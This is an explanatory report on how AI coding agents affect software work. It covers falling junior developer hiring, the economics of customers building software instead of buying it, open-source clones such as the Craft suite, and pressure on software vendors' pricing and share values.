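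The researchers found no detectable change in departures or in the total number of technical staff. The second result is consistent with the fall in hiring. Across all occupations, companies in the sample normally hired about 30 per cent of their workforce each year. If technical jobs are similar, a 36 per cent fall in hiring would leave a company with about 11 per cent fewer technical staff after a full year. Only a fifth of the reviewed companies adopted because of the review, so the average difference would be about 2 per cent, which is easy to miss.

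### Which jobs companies stopped filling

The fall in hiring was in jobs that involve a lot of coding. Hiring of software engineers fell by about 35 per cent at the affected companies, while hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code, did not detectably change. Raymond and Dillon also had an AI model read a million job descriptions from before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each job was coding. By this measure, the average new technical hire's job at the affected companies involved about 11 per cent less coding.

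Junior hiring in software engineering fell 45 per cent, with an interval from 1 to 85 per cent. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall fall, because the underlying difference between junior and senior hiring narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no such difference in systems and infrastructure. Once the researchers allowed for how much coding a job involved, being junior made little further difference. Companies may therefore have been cutting back on coding work, which juniors do more of, rather than on juniors as such. The junior workers averaged about five years of potential experience, so many were not recent graduates.

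The data end in June 2025, months after coding agents appeared, and Raymond and Dillon describe the results as early effects from 2023 and 2024. Since then, agents could have reduced junior hiring further, or increased it by making more projects affordable.

Mar Carpanelli, interviewed in Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, says her own research on Copilot found that adopters hired more engineers, rather than fewer, and looked for a broader range of skills. This matches the simple comparison above, and may be because adopters were already growing faster before they bought Copilot. She adds that nobody knows what will happen to entry-level jobs if AI automates the tasks junior engineers used to learn from.

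### Junior jobs across the economy

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 3.7 per cent of firms had done so, but these firms accounted for about 16 per cent of the jobs in the data.

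Junior employment at adopters moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9 per cent relative to those firms over six quarters. Senior employment kept to its earlier trend. The fall in junior jobs came mainly from slower hiring, and juniors at adopters became less likely to leave.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm in the same quarter, which removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a fall in the firm's sales. After allowing for changes in each industry that affect juniors and seniors differently, they again found a fall of about 9 per cent. These controls do not rule out every other explanation. A firm might respond to a downturn by cutting its junior jobs first, for example, although the researchers found no sign that junior employment at adopters was unusually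 sensitive to interest rates.

Junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, which is odd because AI could automate much less then than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the jobs could come back. Hosseini and Lichtinger also warn against applying their estimate to the whole economy, since people adopters did not hire may have found work at other firms. The estimate also covers every occupation, so it is less informative about software than Raymond and Dillon's study.

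### Young workers in payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use more recent data from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month up to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Software development is among the most exposed.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups after November 2022 and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. As in the other two studies, reduced hiring caused the gap among young workers, and those in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave.

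A gap this large barely affects total employment because young workers make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample. If 8 per cent of developers were aged 22 to 25 and their number fell by 19 per cent, the total would fall by only 1.5 per cent. If the number of older developers rose by 5 per cent at the same time, the total would still grow by about 3 per cent. The number of developers can therefore be at a record high (see "How many software developers are employed") while the job market for beginners is very poor.

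The records for software developers alone show this split. Seldo reports in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* that the number aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data has fallen by 19 per cent since late 2022, while the number aged 41 to 49 has risen by 14 per cent. The earlier 19 per cent figure matches Seldo's by coincidence. It measures a shortfall relative to young people in other jobs, whereas Seldo's measures an actual fall in the number of young developers.

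Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Allowing for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | +3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | +3 |
| Working from home | −15 | +2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | 0 |
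| All three | −8 | +1 |

The −8 for the younger group and all the figures for the older group are indistinguishable from zero. Controlling for education changes the estimates most, but the change is hard to interpret. If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimates are more accurate.

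There are two other reasons for caution. Young people's employment in exposed jobs had been falling relative to other jobs since mid-2020, although until late 2022 the decline only reversed a pandemic boom. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey. The two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points, in professional, information and financial services, which are more relevant to software.

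Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are calculated. Still, three studies with different data and different weaknesses all find less hiring of junior or young workers and no rise in departures, so AI is probably responsible for at least part of the fall.

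### Why juniors are more exposed

Junior developers have traditionally done the well-specified work, such as fixing a known bug or adding a field to a form. Senior developers decide how the system should work, divide the work into tasks and check the results. A coding agent needs a clear task and someone to check its output, so it can take over much of the junior developers' work while giving senior developers more tasks to define and more results to check.

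Hosseini and Lichtinger's model separates three effects. Suppose a team needs 400 hours a week of well-specified work, done by ten juniors, and 200 hours of design and review, done by five seniors.

- **Displacement:** agents take over half of the juniors' work, which leaves 200 hours.
- **Productivity:** AI makes juniors 25 per cent faster at the rest, so it takes 160 hours.
- **Reallocation:** with AI's help, juniors take over some simpler senior work, which adds 20 hours.

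The team now needs 180 hours of junior work, or four and a half people. Seniors do 20 fewer hours of their previous work, but if they also spend 40 hours checking what the agents produce, which the model leaves out, their total rises from 200 hours to 220. The example assumes the team produces the same amount of software as before. If it produced more, it could need more juniors and more seniors.

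Job advertisements provide some evidence for displacement. Tasks that AI can do became less common in adopting firms' advertisements for juniors after 2023, but not in those for seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of senior tasks moving to juniors, so reallocation seems to be small so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, with no similar fall where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

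Experiments have often found that AI speeds up inexperienced workers the most, but this doesn't necessarily mean companies will hire more of them. An experiment gives everyone the same task, whereas a company can decide that it no longer needs a person for that task. The experimental result also may not hold for everyday coding. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) studied 160,097 developers on GitHub and found that AI made experienced developers more productive but had no significant benefit for those early in their careers. If experienced developers do gain more from the tools, companies have another reason to prefer them.

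### The training problem

Today's senior developers mostly learned by doing junior work, which also paid for part of their training. Suppose a company pays a junior developer $100,000 a year, and senior developers spend $40,000 worth of time helping. If the junior's work is worth $130,000, training costs the company $10,000 a year. If agents can do much of that work cheaply, the junior's work might be worth only $60,000, and the cost of training rises to $80,000.

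Suppose that after a year the developer is worth $40,000 a year more than their salary. The company used to recover its costs in three months, but now the developer has to stay for two years for it to recover them. A competitor can offer the developer a slightly higher salary and get most of the benefit without paying for the training. Each company therefore does better by hiring people whom others have trained, but if they all do this, there will eventually be too few experienced developers to hire.

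In principle, juniors could pay for their own training by accepting lower salaries. In this example, covering the full cost would cut the salary from $100,000 to $20,000, and few people could live on that. There is little sign of even smaller pay cuts, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and the starting pay of young workers.

Tracy Camp, who runs the Computing Research Association, has urged companies to invest in entry-level staff, warning that they will otherwise lack mid-level staff in a few years (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*). Universities are taking on some of the cost of training. Georgia Tech, for example, found out what skills the phone company AT&T wanted, then trained students for a month before they started internships there.

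The shortage may never arrive. If agents become good enough at checking and directing work, companies will need fewer seniors too. AI could also make training cheaper. *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, by Beck, argues that the tools can make juniors a more profitable investment, provided companies change how they work with them. In the example above, a junior who learned the job in six months instead of a year would cost $40,000 to train, and the company would recover that cost in one year instead of two. But Daniotti and colleagues' results show no sign that juniors are progressing faster, and companies that expected faster progress would probably be hiring more juniors.

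### Jobs at smaller businesses

Universities told Hollingsworth and Forster that most computing graduates eventually find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI. One Tulane University graduate sent hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI among its staff. A forestry company contacted Georgia Tech for similar reasons.

None of the three main studies measures junior jobs at small firms well. Raymond and Dillon's companies are large, ADP's sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, and Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms with one another. If small firms are hiring the people large firms turn away, junior jobs have fallen less overall than these studies suggest.

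Small firms probably have not made up for all of the drop in junior hiring. About 7.1 per cent of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering are unemployed, and recent graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job. This is partly because the number of recent computing graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, which would have increased competition for jobs even if hiring had held up. But an increase in graduates cannot explain why firms advertise fewer junior positions, a decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger also found at adopters.

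The move towards small firms helps foreign graduates less, because they usually need an employer to sponsor a work visa and many small companies have never sponsored one.

### Pay, skills and enrolment

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter a great deal in technology. For some time after ChatGPT's release, the pay of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone got a rise. If a company used to hire one beginner at $80,000 and another at $120,000, and now hires only the second, average starting pay rises from $100,000 to $120,000.

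Employers increasingly ask for experience. According to Tech Times UK, senior roles made up 71 per cent of the growth in US software listings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent, and some listings fell into both groups. Camp says companies want people who can oversee AI tools without blindly accepting the output, a skill more common among experienced staff. A professor at Tulane told Hollingsworth and Forster that companies now expect graduates to start in something like a middle-management role.

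Students have responded quickly. In spring 2026, enrolment in computer and information sciences was 8.4 per cent lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2 per cent lower at two-year ones, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*. Fear of AI is only one reason, as KQED reports that visa restrictions have also reduced the number of international students, who are especially common on master's courses.

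The 8.4 per cent fall in enrolment is small compared with the earlier boom. If the number of graduates fell by the same percentage, it would still be about 2.7 times what it was a decade before. Most students who enrol now will not graduate until about 2030, so lower enrolment will do little to help today's job seekers and could add to any later shortage of experienced developers. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that more students in other subjects are learning to use AI and write code with it. Some of them may go on to write software in jobs that are not counted as developer jobs.

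## When customers build software instead of buying it

Coding agents let organisations write tools they would once have bought. But writing the code is usually the smaller part of a tool's lifetime cost, so building makes sense mainly for narrow, self-contained tools. About a third of respondents to a 2026 business survey said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions itself. Even so, packaged software has taken a growing share of US software investment.

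### Why organisations buy software

Economists have studied the build-or-buy decision since 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why firms do any work themselves if they can buy what they need on the market. He answered that using the market has costs beyond the price, such as finding a supplier and agreeing terms. A firm does a job itself when organising it internally costs less than buying it.

Oliver Williamson argued that whether making something is cheaper for a firm than buying it depends on how often the firm needs it, how hard the need is to specify in a contract, and how specific the investment is to one customer. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) applies this reasoning to software. Suppose a shipping company pays a vendor to adapt a scheduling program to its unusual routes. The adaptation is useless to anyone else and would be expensive to replace, so the vendor can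 demand a higher price at renewal. Building the program in-house avoids that risk. The risk is smaller for an expenses tool, because many vendors sell similar ones.

The theory therefore predicts that firms build software specific to their business and buy software that everyone needs. Klotz cites a review of 191 articles on outsourcing that broadly supports this prediction.

Coding agents lower the cost of custom software, so a company's needs don't have to be as unusual for building to be worthwhile. They also make building a little more like buying, because the company owns the code but depends on a model provider that charges for each use and may see its source code. Klotz considers the company less dependent on this provider than it would be on a software vendor, because it can take its code to another provider.

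### Adding up the lifetime costs

Malo and colleagues list what a customer would have to add up to compare the two options over a given period:

cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + lock-in

cost of building = first build + checking + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected failures

A customer should build software if building would cost less in total than buying, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. The cost of buying includes integration (connecting the product to the customer's other systems) and lock-in (being tied to the vendor). The cost of building includes the first build, migration (moving data and staff to the new tool), hosting, and failures. The first build includes charges for the AI model that writes and tests the code. Hosting includes charges for any AI model the tool calls while it runs, though many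 tools written by agents call none. The expected cost of failures is their probability multiplied by the loss they would cause.

The comparison between building and buying software covers only the functions the customer uses. A shop that pays for a professional image editor but uses it just to crop photos and remove backgrounds needs only a tool that does those two things.

Malo and colleagues do not estimate these costs, so this example uses invented figures. A company pays $15 a month for each of 40 staff to use a screen recorder and is considering building its own. For simplicity, the example leaves out the costs of integration, administration, lock-in and migration.

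| Cost over three years | Buy | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription (40 seats × $15 × 36 months) | $21,600 | |
| Model charges for the first build | | $500 |
| Staff time to build and check it (60 hours at $80) | | $4,800 |
| Hosting ($50 a month) | | $1,800 |
| Maintenance (4 hours a month at $80) | | $11,520 |
| Expected failures (10% chance of losing $20,000) | | $2,000 |
| Total | $21,600 | $20,620 |

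Building saves $980, which a vendor could offset with a 5 per cent discount (see "What software companies can charge and what investors think they are worth"). The company also pays for the first build at the start, so if it stopped needing the recorder after two years, building would have cost about $1,100 more than subscribing.

The company would save another $5,300 if the first build were free, including staff time, and $5,760 if maintenance costs were halved. About three-quarters of the cost of building comes after the first version works. This fits a common rule of thumb, cited by Klotz, that 60 to 80 per cent of lifetime cost comes after initial development. The rule is based on books published between 1980 and 2002, so it may not hold for software that agents maintain. Klotz expects agents to lower running costs moderately, because they can also fix faults and repeat tests, with new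 costs for model use and oversight offsetting part of the savings.

Developers use AI more for fixing software than for running it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* drew 30,903 responses. When respondents develop with AI, 67 per cent use it to write code in areas they know and 61 per cent to find and fix faults, but only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. If those habits last, agents will cut the cost of repairs sooner than the cost of keeping a tool running.

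The number of users matters even more. With 10 seats, the subscription costs $5,400 over three years, while building still costs about $20,000, and maintenance alone is more than twice the subscription. On these figures, a company needs at least 39 seats before building is cheaper. If agents made the first build free and halved maintenance, 18 seats would be enough. Vendors have a great advantage because they spread maintenance costs across thousands of customers, whereas a company that builds its own software must cover them alone.

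### Which software customers can replace first

Klotz sorts business applications by how complex they are, how specific they are to one firm and how heavily the law regulates them.

| Type of application | Examples | Shift towards building |
|---|---|---|
| Simple utilities | Internal dashboards, basic workflow automation | High |
| Custom applications that set a firm apart | Customer-facing features, the firm's own analytics | High |
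| Standard applications with heavy regulation | Health records, financial reporting | Low |
| Critical systems of record | Core banking, finance and stock systems | Very low |

Customers build simple utilities first because agents do best on well-specified, separate jobs that resemble code they were trained on. These tools are also easy to check, since a user can see at a glance whether two PDF files have been merged correctly. Of the developers who responded to a Stack Overflow survey, 48 per cent said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while 7 per cent trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

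Custom applications threaten vendors less than the table suggests. No standard product fitted these needs well, so firms were already building the software themselves, paying an outside developer or going without.

A company that builds its own regulated software takes on legal responsibility that a certified vendor has spent years learning to manage, and the makers of coding agents disclaim responsibility for the code. Software that many departments share is hard to replace because it has to exchange data reliably with other systems. Malo and colleagues cite SaaSBench, a benchmark on which agents still struggled to configure and connect the parts of large business systems. An error in such a system can cost far more than the $20,000 in the example.

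Klotz derived this ranking from theory and has not tested it against purchases. The ranking also treats each application as a single choice, although Klotz expects many companies to keep a vendor's core system and build the pieces around it. A company could then drop an add-on or some seats and remain a customer.

Some companies lack staff who can direct agents and check their work. Klotz argues that these companies should buy software regardless of the other costs. Knowing the work the software is meant to support helps as much as programming skill. Lucid, a software company, compared commercial tools for researching customer accounts before its product team built one, called Archie, around the company's own data. The team's published account, which Malo and colleagues summarise, describes usage charges, code review, security work and uncertainty about who would maintain the tool.

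### Tools for one person or a few weeks

Some tools hardly need maintenance because only one person uses them or because they are useful for a short time. Suppose an events manager has to assign 300 delegates to workshops over the next six weeks. A small program would save 20 hours of work worth $50 an hour, or $1,000. A developer who needed 30 hours at $80 an hour would charge $2,400, so nobody would have written it before coding agents. With an agent, the manager spends four hours, worth $200, describing and checking the program, pays $20 in model charges for a total of $220, and deletes the program after six weeks.

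When a manager builds a program for their own use, the first build is almost the entire cost, so cheaper coding determines whether building makes more sense than buying. The program also needs no user accounts, manual or support desk. Those savings disappear if colleagues start to depend on it, because someone then has to keep it working after the manager leaves.

The software researcher Geoffrey Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), takes the argument much further. He says today's software was built on the assumption that code is expensive, so it made sense for one team to guess what thousands of people would want, build a single app and distribute copies cheaply. If code became 100 times cheaper, Litt thinks many customers who now buy software would build it instead, and standard apps that users can't change would matter less: "Everyone owns their tools, rather than all of us renting cloned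 ones."

Litt is right about the events manager's program. For the screen recorder, however, making the first build 100 times cheaper would cut the total cost by only a quarter and lower the break-even point from 39 seats to 29, so a small office would still subscribe. The reversal Litt describes therefore depends on maintenance becoming much cheaper too, or on people using many more tools that need none. Whatever code costs, standard apps also have the advantage that new staff already know them and other firms can open the files. Litt suggests looser groups of tools that users can partly modify, which would preserve some of that advantage.

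Tools like the events manager's take no money from vendors, since no one was selling them. This seems to be true of most software that developers build in-house. Malo and colleagues report that of the 13,338 respondents to the Stack Overflow survey who described what they build for their own organisations, 77.3 per cent said small scripts and 63.0 per cent said internal tools for their team. Only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing a paid vendor. Because the respondents are developers who chose to take part, this figure is a poor guide to how many customers have switched. It is still good evidence that the number of private tools can grow rapidly without customers cancelling most of their subscriptions.

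Customers can also drop a product without building anything. Malo and colleagues found no new open-source competitor to QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, and one possible reason is that a general AI assistant can already paraphrase.

### The Craft suite

In late September 2026, a software engineer named Brandon Thomas began using agents to recreate Adobe's creative programs and give them away. He was frustrated by Adobe's subscription costs and cancellation fees, according to Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*. The suite soon grew to include counterparts of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, AutoCAD and the audio program Pro Tools.

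In its first 12 days in public, the project produced 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of Rust in 11,760 commits, according to Malo and colleagues. At least 61 per cent of the commits credited an AI tool, most often Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each application's instruction file tells agents to work on their own and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords.

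The 12-day figure somewhat overstates the speed, because several of the projects began with code written before they became public. Other people also soon contributed to what began as one person's work. By the time of the count, 876 outsiders had proposed changes and 2,075 had reported faults or asked for features. The release files had 4.1 million downloads, but that total includes automatic updates and is a poor measure of how many people rely on the programs.

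The project's own readiness ratings ranged from 38 per cent for the AutoCAD counterpart to 62 per cent for the one modelled on Adobe Illustrator, with a median of 50 per cent. Nine applications were in alpha, an early test stage, and three had not reached it.

Reviewers mostly agreed with those ratings. Creative Bloq found the programs small, at up to about 50 megabytes each, and easy to install, but not ready to replace Photoshop or Premiere. Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, reached the same conclusion for most professionals. Its testers thought the Illustrator counterpart was good enough for ordinary drawing and the PDF program was useful for everyday jobs. They also found uneven speed, missing professional features, trouble exchanging files with other programs, and functions that looked finished only in simple demonstrations.

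Thomas had hoped to fully match Adobe's programs within a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*. By late November the project's website, ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools*, offered 17 applications but still labelled the Photoshop counterpart "early alpha" and the video editor "in development".

Bun's 11-day rewrite, by contrast, went into use, probably in large part because its agents had the original code and more than a million automatic checks to work from. Adobe publishes neither for Photoshop, so the Craft developers have to work out its behaviour from the outside and write their own tests. They say they copied no copyrighted material, but press reports raised legal questions that remain open.

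At a rating of 50 per cent, the suite may suit more or fewer than half of Adobe's customers, because they need different features. An office that only combines PDF files may already have everything it needs, while a magazine that exchanges page layouts with its printer may be unable to switch until the last few features work. Customers who adopt a Craft program get the first build free but, as with any open-source software, still bear the other costs. They have to rely on volunteers for maintenance or pay for it themselves.

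### More alternatives to paid products

Many smaller projects have the same aim. Malo and colleagues searched GitHub for projects whose developers call them an "open source alternative". The rate rose from 3.3 per 100,000 new projects in 2022 to 11.9 in the year to autumn 2026. Among projects that at least ten users had bookmarked, which excludes most empty ones, it rose from 91 to 290 per 100,000.

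The researchers also chose 12 commercial products in advance and looked for open-source substitutes. They found 575 that passed an automatic filter, a third of them started after coding agents appeared in February 2025. All six candidates to replace Screen Studio, a screen recorder, were that recent, as were four of the five for Smallpdf, a set of PDF tools. This fits the prediction that narrow tools are the easiest to replace. The total is an upper limit, though, because the filter relied partly on keywords. Many of the newer projects also have few maintainers (see "What happens to open-source software and shared technical knowledge").

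Users have mostly stayed with the commercial versions. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, publishes installation counts from users who agree to share them. Yearly installs of Notion, an app for notes and project planning, grew from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, while AppFlowy, an open-source alternative, reached only 2.4 per cent of that number. The exception is Bruno, an alternative to Postman, a tool developers use to test connections between programs. Bruno went from almost nothing to 54 per cent of Postman's installs, but Postman's installs more than doubled over the same seven years. Bruno dates from before ChatGPT, so agents contributed little to its early success.

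### How many organisations have skipped a purchase

Public projects and install counts don't include tools that companies keep to themselves. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked about these tools more directly in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey. They collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among people whose organisations regularly use AI, 32 per cent said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because its own staff could build an equivalent with coding agents. Nearly nine in ten organisations use AI, so the share of all respondents would be about 28 per cent if no organisation without AI had made that decision.

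The share was highest in technology, at 41 per cent, and lowest in insurance and the public sector, at 19 and 17 per cent. Regulation does not explain the whole pattern, because the share reached 39 per cent in healthcare and 36 per cent in financial institutions. A hospital may well keep its certified records system but build its own tool for planning shifts. The healthcare and insurance figures each come from fewer than 50 people, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

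McKinsey found that nearly half of its "high performers", organisations that attribute at least 5 per cent of their operating profit to AI, had skipped a software purchase, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The high performers made up only 6 per cent of respondents. Heavy users of agents may have found that building their own software is worthwhile, or companies with strong technical staff may be better at both using agents and building software.

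The question counts an organisation that skipped buying one small feature the same as one that replaced dozens of products. Suppose a company that spends $10 million a year on software builds a tool instead of buying one for $20,000. It would count among the 32 per cent, yet its software spending would be only 0.2 per cent lower. The survey also did not establish whether the tools worked or anyone still used them months later.

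Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* (2026) reports a similar figure, with 35 per cent of teams having replaced functions of at least one subscription product. Retool sells a platform for building internal tools and surveyed its own customers and other builders, so the typical company has probably replaced less. Price is not the only motive. According to Retool, Harmonic, a company that helps investors find start-ups, rebuilt a tool that cost $20,000 a year because the vendor's support was slow. Harmonic now runs 33 internal applications.

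### Why national accounts could miss the change

Packaged software's share of US private software investment rose from 46.3 per cent in 2022 to 49.6 per cent in 2025, according to Malo and colleagues. The share for software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent, and the share for custom work by outside suppliers, which makes up the rest, fell from 39.7 to 37.1 per cent. If customers had replaced packaged products on a large scale, the packaged share should have stopped growing.

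A smaller shift could easily not show up in these figures, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis values in-house software by what firms pay their developers. Recorded investment does not change if agents let the same staff build three times as many internal tools. A tool that an accountant builds with an agent may not be counted at all, since the accountant is not a developer.

If customers build software instead of buying it, spending on packaged software should eventually slow, but the effect would have to be large to be noticeable. If customers' own tools had displaced 1 per cent of the $334.6 billion invested in 2024, or about $3.3 billion, ordinary growth would probably have hidden the loss. The figures also end in 2025, the year coding agents came into wide use, so they mostly cover the period before that.

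The forgone purchases in the McKinsey survey are therefore compatible with the growth in packaged software. Some customers have built software instead of buying it, most likely in place of small products, but this has not yet reduced total purchases.

Malo and colleagues describe a study that would properly measure the shift from buying software to building it. Researchers would choose a task and set a standard for the finished tool before an agent started work, then record every cost, including later maintenance, and track what the customer bought afterwards. No one has yet published such a study on a useful scale. In the meantime, Malo and colleagues propose repeating the developer survey by 2028 to see whether the share of in-house builders replacing a paid vendor has risen above 18.6 per cent. If agents keep improving and that share stays flat, customers were probably paying vendors mostly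 for things other than code.

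## What software companies can charge and what investors think they are worth

American price indexes show no general fall in software vendors' prices up to mid-2026. Software shares still fell sharply. A share price depends mostly on profits many years away, and investors came to doubt that vendors could keep adding seats and raising prices.

### Three ways to lose revenue

Cheaper coding makes it easier for rivals to enter a vendor's market. Suppose a vendor charges each customer $1,000 a year. A rival hopes to win 2,000 customers for five years, but a competing product would cost $10 million to build, or $1,000 per customer per year. Hosting and support would add $300, and advertising and sales staff another $300. The rival would need $1,600 a year from each customer, so it stays out. If agents cut the cost of building to $1 million, the rival would need only $700.

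The vendor does not have to match the rival's price of $700. If switching would cost a customer $1,000 in retraining and data transfer, or $200 a year over five years, the vendor can charge $900 and still keep the customer. A 90 per cent fall in the cost of building then lowers the vendor's price by only 10 per cent. The price might not fall at all if many new rivals compete for the same customers and this raises the cost of sales and advertising from $300 to $400 per customer. A rival would then need $800, and the vendor could keep charging $1,000, though its own sales costs would probably rise too.

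A customer can also win a discount by threatening to build its own tool. In the earlier screen-recorder example, a 5 per cent discount on the $21,600 subscription was enough to keep a customer with 40 staff. If agents made the first build free, the in-house tool would cost $15,320 and the vendor would have to raise the discount to 29 per cent. A customer with 10 staff could not make the same threat, because building would still cost it far more than subscribing. Vendors therefore have a reason to give large customers private discounts instead of cutting the list price.

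Some customers carry out the threat to replace paid software with their own. In December 2025, an executive at Cursor wrote that the company had replaced Sanity, a paid system for managing web pages, with its own setup, saving tens of thousands of dollars in fees. Sanity replied that its product also helps teams work together, which Cursor's setup could not easily reproduce, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. Cursor makes coding agents, so it was better able than most customers to build a replacement and had more reason to publicise the switch.

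The third pressure is that customers may need fewer seats, which can reduce a vendor's revenue even without competition from a rival or an in-house tool. If AI let the company in the earlier example, which pays $120,000 a year for 200 seats, do the same work with 150 people, it would pay $90,000. The vendor would have to raise the price of a seat by a third to make up the difference. If it had to cut the price by 10 per cent instead, its revenue from this customer would be 32.5 per cent lower than before.

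*Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer records, told analysts in December 2026 that seats were "durable". Benioff has an obvious interest in that view, but it fits the employment figures so far, which show slower hiring rather than mass layoffs.

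### Charging for use or results

A vendor that expects to lose seats can charge for the work its software does. The customer pays either for each task the software attempts (pricing by use) or only for each task that succeeds (pricing by result). The research firm IDC predicts that pure seat pricing will be obsolete by 2028, according to *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (2026).

Suppose the vendor in the last example adds an agent that answers questions from its customer's clients, and charges $1 for each question the agent resolves. If the agent resolves 30,000 questions a year, the vendor recovers the $30,000 it lost on seats. But the vendor has to pay a model provider for every attempt. If each attempt costs 30 cents and 60 per cent succeed, each resolved question costs the vendor 50 cents.

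| | 200 seats | 150 seats plus the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of serving seats (10% of their price) | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Model charges | $0 | $15,000 |
| Left for development, sales and profit | $108,000 | $96,000 |

The vendor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If the agent resolved only 30 per cent of questions, each success would cost $1 in model charges and the vendor would earn nothing on it. Charging 50 cents for every attempt would shift that risk from the vendor to the customer.

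Many vendors instead include AI features in a fixed subscription. They lose money on a user who pays $50 a month and makes requests that cost $60. Vendors may raise subscription prices to protect their margins as people use these features more, according to *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), published by the US Federal Reserve. Software can therefore become more expensive to buy even as it gets cheaper to write.

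Optimists expect the new pricing to open up a much larger market. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* cites Alex Rampell of the investment firm a16z, who compares about $350 billion of spending on business software with about $6 trillion on white-collar services. A vendor that sells finished work could compete for the spending on services, but it is unlikely to collect most of it. If a person costs $5 to answer a question and an agent does it for $1, $5 of wages becomes $1 of software revenue. Competition between agents could then push the price towards the 50 cents that each answer costs the vendor.

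Goldman Sachs forecasts that the market for application software will grow by 13 per cent a year to $780 billion in 2030, with agents making up more than 60 per cent of it. Growth at that rate implies a market of about $420 billion in 2025. Software other than agents would account for at most about $310 billion in 2030, so revenue from conventional products could fall considerably even if this optimistic forecast is correct.

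### Whether buyers pay less

However, the US consumer price index for software and accessories, which Barbarino and colleagues examine, has recently risen sharply. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for 25 years, but rose by about 20 per cent in the four months from November 2025 to March 2026, an annualised rate of 73 per cent. In June it was 17 per cent higher than a year earlier, the largest annual rise on record, according to Charles Schwab (2026).

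Much of that rise may have little to do with what vendors charge for the same software. The index includes flash drives, whose prices rose by about 70 per cent in those months as AI data centres bought up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues attribute between a tenth and about a quarter of the increase to storage products. The index also makes no explicit adjustment for quality, so when a vendor adds an AI assistant to a product and raises the price, the whole increase can count as inflation. In one of their scenarios, correcting for both problems removes well over half of the rise. However, they measure quality by the benchmark scores of new AI models, which are a very rough guide to improvements in products such as spreadsheets.

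Producer prices are more relevant to the argument because they record what vendors receive from businesses as well as households. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows that prices at software publishers overall rose by 1.7 per cent between January and May 2026. The bureau also reports that prices for application software, such as office and accounting programs, rose by 7.8 per cent from December 2025 to April 2026, while prices for system software, such as operating systems, fell by 8 per cent from December to March. The system software index dropped by about 10 per cent in January and then recovered slightly, which suggests that a few vendors' annual price changes can move it a lot.

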